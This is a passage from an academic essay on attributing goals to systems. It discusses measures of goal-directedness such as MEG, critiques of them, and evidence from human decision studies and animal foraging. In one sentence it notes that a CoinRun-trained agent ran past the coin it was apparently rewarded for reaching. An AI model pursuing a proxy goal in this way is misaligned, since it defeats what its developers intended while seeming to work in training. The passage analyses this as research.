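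In the other experiment every agent acted perfectly, but the goal region grew from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the real reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues explain that an easier task can be done well in more ways, so doing it well is weaker evidence of purpose. The score for the real reward did fall overall, though it rose slightly at the last step. The other score stayed high because a perfect agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts it better than the real reward does. In the top row the search found a worse reward than the real one, which shows that the network can miss the best reward and that its scores are therefore only lower bounds.

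A perfect agent in the original world scored 37.8, but one that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4. The score fell by over nine-tenths, though the agent's behaviour had surely not become that much less purposeful. A likely reason is that the measure models agents as making minor mistakes more often than serious ones, whereas an agent with random lapses is as likely to step off a cliff as to waste a move in safety. No value of β describes such an agent well. A low score can therefore mean that the goal is wrong, or only that the agent makes mistakes of a kind the measure does not model. The agents on Orseau and colleagues' list make all wrong moves equally often, so their method would work better on this one.

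The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the goal of producing the text it produces would be pointless. If an agent pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that a low score means there is a lack of evidence for a goal, not that the agent has none.

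The score also describes behaviour only in the situations that the system meets. Two policies may differ only in the first square, where one turns left and the other right. If they then stay in different parts of the world, their scores can differ by any amount. For the same reason, no one could have predicted from a score on CoinRun's training levels that the agent would run past the coin.

Finally, an observer can't compute MEG from records alone, because she has to run other policies in the same environment, and in large environments the calculation may be impossible in practice. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for a measure that takes less computation. They compare how likely a policy is to result from optimizing a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to be picked at random, and they train a classifier to estimate the ratio.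 In small random worlds with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that kept moving and kept more states within reach got higher ratings. They also tried a version on a language model. Once trained, the classifier rates policies quickly, but a forecaster can't tell from the rating what the goal is.

### Predicting the decision and predicting the result

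An agent might have 100 possible actions, 50 of which achieve its goal, and always choose among those 50 with equal probability. A forecaster who knows this gives a probability of 2% to the action the agent takes, hardly better than the 1% she would give by guessing, but she is certain that the agent will achieve its goal.

MEG gives this agent a low score. In general, if *k* of *n* actions succeed and the agent picks evenly among them, the best model assigns each a probability of 1/*k*, so the score is

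ln(1/*k*) − ln(1/*n*) = ln(*n*/*k*).

With 50 of 100 this is 0.69, as much as a perfect mouse earns with a single turn. The formula extends to agents that sometimes fail. If a random agent would succeed with probability *b* and this one succeeds with probability *q*, choosing evenly among the good actions and among the bad ones, its score is

*q* ln(*q*/*b*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *b*)).

| Actions that succeed | How often a random agent succeeds | How often this agent succeeds | Score |
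|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 100% | 4.61 |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 100% | 2.30 |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 100% | 0.69 |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.01 |
| 1 of 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 40% | 4.85 |

The agent in the last row fails more often than it succeeds, yet it has the highest score in the table. The high score is reasonable if we want to know whether the agent's successes are accidental, since luck doesn't explain hitting one target in a million 40% of the time. The score would be a poor guide for deciding whether to rely on the agent.

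The score subtracts what chance would have achieved anyway. With 50 good actions out of 100, knowing the goal doubles both the probability the forecaster gives to the action, from 1% to 2%, and the probability she gives to success, from 50% to 100%. Each is a gain of ln 2 in log probability. But someone who only wants to know whether the result will happen has no reason to subtract anything. With a fence along the edge in CliffWorld, even a clumsy agent would reach the goal more often, so a forecast of success would be safer. The score would probably fall, though, because reaching the goal would no longer take much skill.

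To work out an agent's chance of success from its score, a forecaster must also know how often a random agent would succeed. Even then, a score of 0.19 could belong to a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time or one that finds it 20% of the time. Counting successes is an easier way to estimate that chance, but evidence of purpose can still help her predict how an agent will do in new situations. An agent that repeatedly hits a small target is probably steering towards it, and may find a way round a new obstacle. An agent that always succeeds at a task where half of all actions would work has given little evidence of steering, so it may fail at a harder task.

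### Optimization power

Yudkowsky had proposed a simpler measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which scores results directly. The score is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that a random choice would produce a result at least as good by the agent's own preferences. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, someone gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the score is log₂(8/2), or 2 bits.

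If 50 of 100 actions succeed and an agent always picks one of them, the answer is 1 bit when the random choice is among actions. MEG's 0.69 is the same quantity in nats, since ln 2 is 0.69. The two measures differ when luck is involved. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of a million to one scores 19.9 bits on the first measure. MEG would give her 0, because she had no way to choose a winning ticket and we can't infer from her choice whether she wanted to win. A single win, however improbable, is weak evidence of skill if a great many people bought tickets.

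Yudkowsky's measure also depends on what counts as a random choice. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by asking what exactly a million random tries would be. Yudkowsky's example is a play as good as Shakespeare's. Someone who types random letters is far less likely to produce one than someone who picks random words from a dictionary, so the same play would get many more bits if the random choice is among letters. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl might also get many bits if the random choice is among all the places on the bowl's surface, although the ball has no goal.

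*Optimisation Measures*, the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, set out what a measure of optimisation should do and reported evidence against this being a fruitful approach. The hope for a theory of optimisation comes from the measure's resemblance to Claude Shannon's measure of information, which underlies the theory of communication.

### Goals and beliefs that fit anything

MEG calculates what an agent would do from how its environment actually behaves. Orseau and colleagues did the same in their maze, although their general method also allows for an agent that is still learning about its surroundings. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore the real environment and let an observer attribute any goal and beliefs to a system, as long as its behaviour would be the best way to reach the goal if the beliefs were true. They prove that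 for every system that never acts at random, some combination of goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the single best way to reach the goal. The observer can easily construct such a combination by supposing the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible.

This extends the previous section's point about the ambiguity of rewards to beliefs. Orseau and colleagues exclude such empty attributions by allowing only a few goals or by penalizing long descriptions. MacDermott and colleagues do so by ruling out goals that concern the system's own actions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their theory lacks a crucial part of Dennett's, a way to tell which systems the intentional stance suits better than others. They suspect that the answer involves limits on what real agents can remember and compute.

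Attributed beliefs that predict what an agent does may be a poor guide to where it is. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. There is a 90% chance that its first move succeeded and took it into room X, and a 10% chance that the move failed and took it into room Y. It can't tell which room it is in. To succeed on its next move, it would have to press button A in X or button B in Y. It should press B, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded and its choice doesn't matter. An observer could predict this choice perfectly by describing the agent as believing that it is in Y, though the odds are nine to one that it is in X. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update attributed beliefs in this way, using Bayes' rule as though the agent had learned at every step that it had not yet succeeded.

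Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine a system's internal states instead of comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) They assume the observer knows these states and ask whether she can interpret each one as a belief. The beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires when new input arrives, and every action must be the best one given the current belief and some goal.

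They give an example of a machine that passes. Its internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as the probability that a hidden switch is in position 1. If the number is 0, the machine is certain that the switch is in position 2. In the problem that Biehl and Virgo use, the switch then moves to position 1 half the time. The input "1" has a probability of 0.2 if the switch is now in position 1 and 0.6 if it is in position 2. By Bayes' rule, a machine that receives this input should give position 1 a probability of

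(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25,

and the machine's own formula does change its number from 0 to 0.25.

Passing this test is much harder than matching behaviour from the outside. But applying it requires knowing how the system works internally, which the intentional stance was meant to make unnecessary. It also rules out any system whose reasoning is only approximately correct, which presumably includes every animal. The system's beliefs have to be consistent but not true, so a system that passes may still fail at everything it attempts.

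### Is any of this objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG measures only how well a system fits the framework someone has chosen to describe it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases are less damaging than they look. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese where there is none, and another that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Random behaviour is then as good as any other, so they worry that the definition makes every mouse goal-directed towards things it can't affect. But MEG gives all these mice a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it doesn't harm a forecaster, because she can correctly take 0 to mean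 that attributing the goal would not improve her predictions.

It is harder to decide how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that wants cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want it now or later, or may really want to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Conditions like these can be added without end, and each makes a new goal. But a forecaster has to choose among these goals only if they lead to different predictions about something she cares about. If they do, she can often test which one fits, for example by replacing the cheese with bread and seeing what the mouse does.

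The most serious difficulty arises when a second mouse competes for the cheese, because the best move for each mouse then depends on the other's. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG treats everything except the agent as an environment with fixed odds. Methods from game theory can handle both mice, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of choices. A forecaster could instead treat the second mouse as part of the environment and measure its habits. This works only until the mouse changes those habits, which it has good reason to do if it is trying to win and others have noticed them.

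Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can find goals by looking inside a system, as Xu and Rivera tried to do. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not store their goals in any standard form. The evidence is thin, because they tried only a few kinds of classifier, and the language-model experiment they criticise used a network's internal activity rather than its weights.

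They hold that following Dennett means giving up objective measurement, because on his view several interpretations of a system can be equally good. Xu and Rivera likewise take the intentional stance to mean there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is an agent. This reading fits Dennett's view in 1971 better than his view in *True Believers*, where it is a matter of fact whether the stance would work, even though observers choose whether to adopt it.

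MEG shows how both halves of that position can be true. Someone chose to score the mouse on cheese, to compare it with random movement and to use logarithms, but given those choices the answer is 0.19 for everybody, including people who think that mice have no goals. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from the train, but nobody can choose the result. Physicists can convert a speed measured from the train into one measured from the platform, however, while no rule converts a mouse's score for cheese into its score for avoiding hunger, or a comparison with chance into a comparison with devices. Rajcic and Søgaard are therefore right that there is no single fact about how goal-directed a mouse is, but there are many facts about how well particular goals predict what it does. Those facts are enough to support Dennett's claim, and they are the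 only ones a forecaster can use.

Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat the measures as tools if their users state the assumptions. But they would prefer to put AI systems into realistic simulations with other agents and observe their behavior without attributing goals to them. This avoids many of the difficulties above, and a record of a system's behavior in a hundred simulated offices would be valuable to anyone about to put it in a real one. However, Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that people may later use these systems in ways that the simulations didn't cover. To predict what a system would do in a new setting, an observer has to decide which features of the simulated settings affected its behavior, and guessing what it was trying to achieve is one of the few ways to do that.

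## How well the assumption of rationality predicts people and animals

In *True Believers*, Dennett wrote that the intentional stance describes an objective pattern, and called this empirical claim "confirmed beyond skepticism". Psychologists, economists and biologists have tested the claim more precisely than his everyday examples do, by working out what a rational agent would do and counting how often people or animals do it.

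### Predicting mistakes

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in 1981), the American philosopher Stephen Stich describes a boy who gives a customer the wrong change at a lemonade stand. Dennett had claimed that when people surprise us, we first look for a belief or desire that would make sense of what they did. Stich thought this was plainly false of the boy. The customer supposes that he isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat her out of two cents.

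An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which real people can't do. Stich imagined a safety engineer, Oscar, whose data implied that a factory was about to explode. Nobody could have seen this at the time, because the proof needed a theorem that a mathematician didn't discover until six months later. An observer who assumed Oscar was ideally rational would have expected him to stop the work.

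Stich contrasted him with Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. Otto says he knew the rule, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to give the order. Hardly anyone would believe him. Stich concluded that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. We accept errors we can imagine making, and look for hidden motives only when we can't.

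Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, argue that reliable regularities are all we need to predict behavior. If a chess player always falls for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, his opponent can predict that he will fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Almost everyone sees the Moon as larger near the horizon, so we can predict that a stranger will too, even though psychologists disagree about the cause. A householder who has never asked whether delivering the newspaper is the newsboy's best option still expects it tomorrow, because the newsboy reliably does what he intends to do.

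Fodor and Lepore add that beliefs would have some predictive value even if people drew an obvious conclusion only 87% of the time. They made this figure up for the sake of argument, but it implies that predictions would be less reliable for longer chains of reasoning. If each step independently succeeded 87% of the time, a person would complete a chain of five steps only about half the time.

### Dennett's reply

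Dennett answered Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, also published in 1981. In his example, the assumption of rationality fails to predict a mistake in subtraction but still predicts almost all the behaviour around it. The lemonade costs 12 cents, and the boy takes a quarter and returns 11 cents. If the customer points out the mistake, she can expect him to look surprised, blush, apologise and hand over two more cents. She expects surprise because she thinks he believed the change was right, and an apology because she thinks he doesn't want to cheat.

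The boy who gave the wrong change may have thought that 25 minus 12 is 11, miscounted the coins, or briefly forgotten the price. Dennett held that there may be no right answer about what the boy believed, because beliefs and desires describe sensible behaviour and a slip is a breakdown in it. He had written elsewhere that we do predict lapses, as when an onlooker tells a chess player that her opponent will forget about her knight once she moves her queen. But he thought that such predictions rest on loose generalisations about human weakness, and that a rigorous version would belong to the design or physical stance.

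He also denied that being rational means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He used "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking, so Oscar could be perfectly rational without knowing the theorem. But this makes the assumption of rationality harder to test unless someone sets the standard of good thinking beforehand, as the studies below do.

Stich distinguishes a hard line in Dennett's writings, which treats departures from ideal rationality as minor, from a soft line, which allows separate theories of agents with particular weaknesses. Dennett was uneasy about the soft line and compared it to a chess rule that would make a game legal if it contained no more than a certain number of illegal moves. But he granted that people learn generalisations about one another from experience, and claimed only that these are "laid over a fundamental generative and normative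 framework".

If Stich is right, we should be good at predicting those who think as we do, including their mistakes, and bad at predicting creatures very unlike us. Dennett's account implies that we can predict even unfamiliar creatures well if they are well designed for their surroundings, and that we should have trouble wherever the design is poor, even with our friends. The evidence partly supports both. Familiar errors are often easier to predict than correct reasoning, as Stich expected, but biologists have predicted the behaviour of animals whose experience they can't imagine.

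### Five right answers out of 128

The British psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people a reasoning problem with four cards. In one version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People choose the cards they must turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number breaks the rule.

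Only 5 of 128 students chose correctly. Stich used this result as evidence of human irrationality, and pointed out that the wrong answers were not scattered at random. In 1970, Johnson-Laird and Wason published a count of what the students chose, here put in terms of the vowel rule:

| Cards chosen | Students | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel and even number | 59 | 46% |
| Vowel only | 42 | 33% |
| Vowel, even number and odd number | 9 | 7% |
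| Vowel and odd number (correct) | 5 | 4% |
| Anything else | 13 | 10% |

There are sixteen possible selections from four cards, so a forecaster who guessed at random would be right about 6% of the time. A forecaster who expected the students to choose correctly would have been right only 4% of the time. A forecaster could have been right 46% of the time, without knowing any logic, by expecting the students to pick the two cards mentioned in the rule.

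The assumption of rationality does better on the coarser question of whether students would include the vowel, a card they needed to turn. At least 115 of them, or 90%, did. It also predicts many things that aren't in the table, such as that the students would understand the instructions, try to answer correctly and look at the cards before choosing. Dennett could reasonably count these as successes, but they don't help predict which cards the students would choose.

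The error also depends on the wording. People do much better when the rule connects things realistically than when it connects letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Someone who had memorised the table would therefore predict choices in the realistic version badly, and expecting the correct choice works much better there than it does with letters and numbers.

### How much of the predictable part a theory captures

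A count of right and wrong predictions doesn't show whether a better theory was possible. If people asked to name a random digit really did choose at random, nobody could predict them more than a tenth of the time, and it would be unfair to blame a theory for the other nine-tenths. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They call it completeness:

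(error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − smallest possible error).

The naive guess ignores the details of each case. The smallest possible error is the error left after a forecaster makes the best possible use of those details, and researchers can estimate it from many people's answers to the same questions. Suppose the naive guess has an error of 100, the best possible forecast an error of 60 and the theory an error of 64. The theory has removed 36 of the 40 points that anyone could remove, so it is 90% complete. Its predictions may still be far from exact, because no theory that uses the same information can reduce the error below 60.

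Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to the prices people put on lotteries, their first attempts at unfamiliar games, and the sequences they produce when asked to imitate coin tosses. Completeness varied widely and was highest for lotteries, where cumulative prospect theory captured about 95% of the predictable variation.

That success doesn't belong to the assumption of rationality. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built prospect theory to describe how people depart from it. In the 1992 version, people treat a chance *p* of winning as if it were

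*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ),

and Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains. A 1% chance then counts as about 5.5%, and a 90% chance as about 71%. The theory also says that each extra pound adds a little less value than the one before. Put together, these estimates imply that a typical person would find a 1% chance of £1,000 as good as £37 for certain, and a 90% chance of it as good as about £680. On average the two gambles pay £10 and £900.

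Caution alone doesn't explain both prices. A rational person who dislikes risk would value each gamble below its average payment, but the first price is well above it. A forecaster who assumes that people are rational but cautious will therefore consistently underestimate how much they value long shots. She can correct for this with prospect theory's formula, but she still has to assume that people want more money, roughly understand the odds and choose what seems better to them. Prospect theory therefore changes only part of the intentional stance.

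In games, each player also has to predict the others. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports an experiment in which each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won. If everyone is rational and knows that everyone else is, they should all choose 0. The average first choice was about 37. A player who expected this should have chosen about 25, and one who assumed everyone was rational would have chosen 0 and lost.

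In later rounds, the players' choices fell towards 0. The direction of this change fits Dennett's view, since the players were learning to do what the assumption of rationality predicts. But to predict the winner of any given round, an observer needed to know how far the choices had fallen.

### Ten thousand gambles and a model of everyone

With enough data, researchers can use machine learning to search for a theory of choice. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) had people choose between two gambles in nearly 10,000 problems. They then trained neural networks on these choices under a series of restrictions. The most restricted network had to multiply the value of each prize by its probability, as classical theory requires, but could learn the values from the data. Less restricted networks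 could also distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, or let the value of each prize depend on the rest of the problem.

The looser versions predicted better once they had enough data. This shows that people treat the same prize and the same odds differently in different problems, which neither classical theory nor prospect theory allows. Peterson and colleagues propose a model that mixes two ways of valuing prizes and two ways of weighing odds, with the problem determining how much each counts. Their model predicted almost as well as an unrestricted network and is far easier to understand.

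In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found that some of what neural networks learned from online participants' choices between gambles may be peculiar to those participants. In some problems, one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened. A rational person would always pick that gamble, and people in laboratory studies usually did, but the online participants' choices were closer to an even split, as if more of them were guessing. A model trained on such data will predict less rational choices than people make when they pay attention. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether an error is common to people in general or specific to inattentive online participants.

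Centaur applies the same approach to a much wider range of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by further training a large language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data more accurately than the specialised models that psychologists had built for that task. Its predictions also stayed accurate after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story.

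This is a strong result for predicting behaviour in familiar experiments, and Centaur achieved it without being given a description of what a rational participant would do. Its critics doubt that it has learned how people think. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that it could repeat 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven, and that it gave reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve.

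*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports a more telling test, in which the instructions for some tasks were replaced with an order always to choose the same answer. A participant who understood the order and wanted to cooperate would follow it, as the intentional stance predicts. Centaur kept predicting much the same choices as participants had made under the original instructions. Records of past choices are a better guide to an experiment that people have already done many times, but when someone changes the task, it is better to reason about what participants are trying to do.

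### What an animal should eat

Dennett extended the stance to clams and trees. In his examples, a clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and a gardener in a place with late storms should plant apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". He again justified this by appealing to natural selection.

Stich objected that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid all similar food permanently. Suppose being poisoned does as much harm as a hundred good meals do good, and 2% of the similar foods are poisonous. Avoiding them all is then the right policy, even though the belief that a given one is poisonous would be false 98% of the time. An observer could predict this animal well by asking what it ought to do, but would predict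 it poorly if they assumed that its beliefs are mostly true.

Biologists who study foraging usually leave beliefs out and ask directly what an animal should do to gain the most energy. Optimal diet theory, developed in the 1960s and 1970s, applies this to the choice of food. Suppose an animal meets a good kind of prey λ₁ times per second of searching. Each item yields energy *e*₁ and takes *h*₁ seconds to catch and eat. A poorer kind yields *e*₂ and takes *h*₂ seconds. The animal should ignore the poorer kind whenever

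λ₁*e*₁ / (1 + λ₁*h*₁) > *e*₂ / *h*₂.

An animal should ignore poor prey if it gains energy faster by eating only good prey than it would while handling a poor item. Suppose good prey yield 10 units of energy, poor prey yield 4, and both take 5 seconds to eat. An animal that finds a good item after every 5 seconds of searching gains 1 unit a second from good prey alone. Eating a poor item would yield only 0.8 units a second, so it should leave poor prey. If it has to search 20 seconds for each good item, its rate from good prey alone falls to 0.4 and it should eat both. How common the poor prey are makes no difference, a surprising prediction that experimenters can test.

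In *Optimal diet theory* (2001), Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed 134 studies of the theory. It generally worked for animals that eat things that can't escape, such as seeds, leaves, nectar and clams, but often failed for animals that hunt moving prey. Their explanation was that a seed-eater's diet mostly reflects its own choices, while a hunter's also depends on which prey it happens to notice and which get away, so a fish may eat mainly slow prey without preferring them.

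The failed predictions about moving prey are therefore weak evidence that hunters choose badly. They show that a forecaster who knows what an animal wants, and has good reason to think it chooses well, can still be wrong about what it eats, because the prey have goals too.

Even where the theory works, it predicts the direction of a change better than its exact form. It implies that an animal should switch abruptly from eating everything to ignoring poor prey. In a 1970s experiment, great tits took worms from a moving belt and became choosier when large worms were more frequent, as the theory predicts. But they changed gradually and never stopped taking small worms altogether.

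### Animals that stay too long

A bee that visits one flower after another has to decide when to leave each one. The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, says that an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there falls to the best average rate it can achieve over the whole journey. If *g*(*t*) is the food gained after time *t* in a patch and τ is the travel time between patches, the best time to leave satisfies

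*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + τ).

Longer journeys between patches should therefore lead to longer stays. If the gain after *t* minutes in a patch is 10√*t*, the best stay is exactly as long as the journey, so an animal that travels for 4 minutes should stay for 4.

*State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed 26 studies. Animals usually stayed longer in patches where the theorem predicted longer stays, but they also tended to stay longer than predicted. Nonacs argued that the theorem leaves out things that matter to a real animal, such as its hunger and its risk of being eaten on the way to the next patch. An animal that takes these into account may be right to stay longer.

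This explanation is plausible, but it shows how a biologist can rescue the assumption of rationality by adding another goal after a prediction fails. Nonacs's version, however, makes further predictions that could turn out false. For example, if danger between patches explains the long stays, removing the danger should shorten them.

The size of the error depends on what someone wants to predict. In the example above, the best stay of 4 minutes brings in 2.5 units of food a minute, and an animal that stays for 6 minutes gets about 2.45. A forecaster who assumed perfect behaviour would be wrong about the length of the stay by 50% but wrong about the intake by only 2%. Near the best policy, fairly large mistakes in behaviour often reduce the result only slightly, so the assumption can predict the result well even when it predicts the behaviour badly.

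An animal that can't judge the time exactly would also lose less by staying too long than by leaving too soon. If it leaves after 2 minutes, its intake is nearly 6% below the best possible. This difference depends on the shape of the curve and doesn't show that real animals stay late for this reason, but it shows that a consistent error could be the product of good design.

### Correcting for a consistent error

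Jones allowed for random noise when he bet on Dennett's dots, but noise that leans one way is better news for a forecaster, because she can remove the lean. The average squared error of a set of predictions is

(average error)² + (spread of the errors around that average)².

Suppose an optimal-foraging model predicts departures 4 minutes too early on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The typical (root-mean-square) error is then √(16 + 9), or 5 minutes. The forecaster can reduce this error to 3 minutes by adding 4 minutes to each prediction, even if she doesn't know why the animals stay late. If the errors had averaged zero with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the same records would have shown no average error to correct.

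Most of the failures described here are systematic. People overvalue long shots, students turn over the cards that a rule mentions, players in Nagel's game start too high, and foragers stay too long. Stich's objection is strongest for these cases, since a forecaster who knows about the error will predict better than one who relies on rationality alone. Dennett's reply is also partly right, because each correction adjusts a prediction first worked out from goals and circumstances. A forecaster who knew only that foragers stay too long couldn't predict when they will leave, because she needs the rational departure time before she can add 4 minutes to it.

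A forecaster has to base her correction to the rational answer on conditions like those she wants to predict. Adding 37 to that answer works for the first round of Nagel's game, but after a few rounds it would make the prediction worse. A correction based on the original card problem would also make predictions worse when someone rewrites the rule in realistic terms. In a new setting, she can calculate what a rational agent would do before she has any record of how people there depart from it. Until she has that record, she should give a wider range of possible results and be most careful about predicting exact choices in problems that people find hard.

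## When attributing goals stops being worth it

A forecaster who keeps having to correct predictions based on a system's goals may do better to leave the goals out. Attributing a goal is worth it only if it predicts better than her best alternative, such as a wiring diagram, a record of past behaviour or a plain guess, after accounting for the effort each method takes. Even an attribution that is right every time isn't worth making if an alternative predicts just as well with less effort.

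### The lectern, the thermostat and the light switch

Dennett asked his audience to think of the lectern in the room as a fully rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that, and Dennett had picked the belief and desire to match. If the lectern had rolled towards the door, he could just as easily have said that it wanted to leave.

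Attributing a goal to lightning can be useful. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. He said you can protect an underground water pump by giving the lightning a better, more obvious path. This is sound advice, and a householder can follow it without knowing any physics. A physicist would give the same advice but could also work out how thick the cable has to be.

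Whether it is worth attributing goals to a thermostat also depends on what a person knows. Someone who doesn't understand how it works can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and turns off the boiler when it thinks the room has reached that temperature. Dennett called this "a handy and largely innocuous crutch", which an engineer doesn't need. The attribution predicts equally well for both people, but only the first gains from using it, because the engineer has a better way to predict the thermostat, from its workings.

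In *Agent-oriented programming* (1993), the computer scientist Yoav Shoham gives the example of a light switch. We can describe it as a cooperative agent that can pass current at will and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We flick the switch to tell it what we want. Shoham considers this description coherent but writes that it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply. He draws on McCarthy's distinction between legitimate and useful attributions. Attributing beliefs to the switch is legitimate because it expresses the same information about the switch as it would about a person, but it isn't useful because it doesn't help anyone understand, predict or repair the switch.

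An attribution can remain useful even when we understand the mechanism. Shoham describes researchers who studied networks of processors that send one another messages. They found themselves reasoning that processor A did not yet know the network was working again, that processor B knew this, and that B would therefore hold back its next message. They could have replaced every "knows" with a description of the processors' states, but their statements would have become complicated and hard to think with.

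These researchers used a formal theory in which a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows. This assumption did no harm because the processors' reasoning was so simple that its difficulty hardly mattered. But Shoham points out that the same theory is useless for studying codes based on number theory. These codes keep a message secret because an eavesdropper can't work out in time what follows from the numbers she has seen. A forecaster using the theory would predict that every eavesdropper reads every message. So whether an attribution is useful depends on the question being asked about the system.

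### What extra accuracy costs

In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, Dennett says that predictions from the physical stance trump those from the design stance, which trump those from the intentional stance. The more powerful methods need more calculation, usually an unbearable amount, and they are less portable, meaning that what someone learns about one system is harder to apply to another.

If you throw a brick at someone, you can easily predict that he will duck, because he will see it coming and won't want it to hit him. To predict this from physics, you would have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and then the signals from his optic nerve to his muscles. You would have to start again for the next person, whose nerves are different, while the prediction from beliefs and desires applies to almost anyone.

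The ranking holds when a forecaster has all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes. A physicist who left one car out of her calculation might wrongly predict that Mrs Gardner's husband would reach home unhurt, or that he wouldn't arrive at all. A rough physical model can easily be less accurate than a sensible guess about what someone wants, so a forecaster has to compare the methods as she can actually use them.

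Dennett gave no formula for weighing fewer errors against more calculation, but a simple one captures the idea. Let *V* be how much more a correct prediction is worth than a wrong one. Let *a*₁ and *c*₁ be the accuracy and cost of predicting from goals, and *a*₂ and *c*₂ the accuracy and cost of predicting from the mechanism. It pays to switch to the mechanism when

*V* × (*a*₂ − *a*₁) > *c*₂ − *c*₁.

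Suppose a forecaster predicts correctly 90% of the time with the intentional stance, at $1 per prediction, and 99% of the time with a mechanical model, at $50 per prediction. The model costs an extra $49 per prediction. If a correct prediction is worth $100, the extra accuracy is worth only $9 on average, so she should keep the stance. She should switch once a correct prediction is worth more than about $544 ($49/0.09). At $1,000, for example, the extra accuracy is worth $90.

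High stakes therefore favour studying the mechanism, but a forecaster needn't study it for every prediction. Suppose she has to make 100 predictions, of which 95 are worth 100 each and five are worth 1,000 each:

| Method | Expected value of correct predictions | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals for all 100 | 13,050 | 100 | 12,950 |
| Mechanical model for all 100 | 14,355 | 5,000 | 9,355 |
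| Mechanical model for the five grave cases only | 13,500 | 345 | 13,155 |

Someone predicting a system's behaviour does best by using the model only for serious cases. She has to recognise those cases beforehand, and attributing goals to the system is often the easiest way to do that.

Whether the model is worth building also depends on how often she can reuse it. If she spends the extra 49 once, to build a model that makes ten predictions, the break-even value falls from 544 to about 54. But she may have to rebuild the model whenever its subject changes, as people do when they learn and AI systems do when their makers retrain them. Delay matters too, because a prediction that arrives after the event is useless.

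The formula can mislead her if she uses accuracy figures from ordinary cases. A mechanical model that is right 99% of the time may still be wrong about the one decision that matters, just as Jones could be right about Ella's dinner and wrong about her life. She needs to know the gain in accuracy for serious cases, but she usually has few records of how either method performed in them.

### Three ways the attribution can fail

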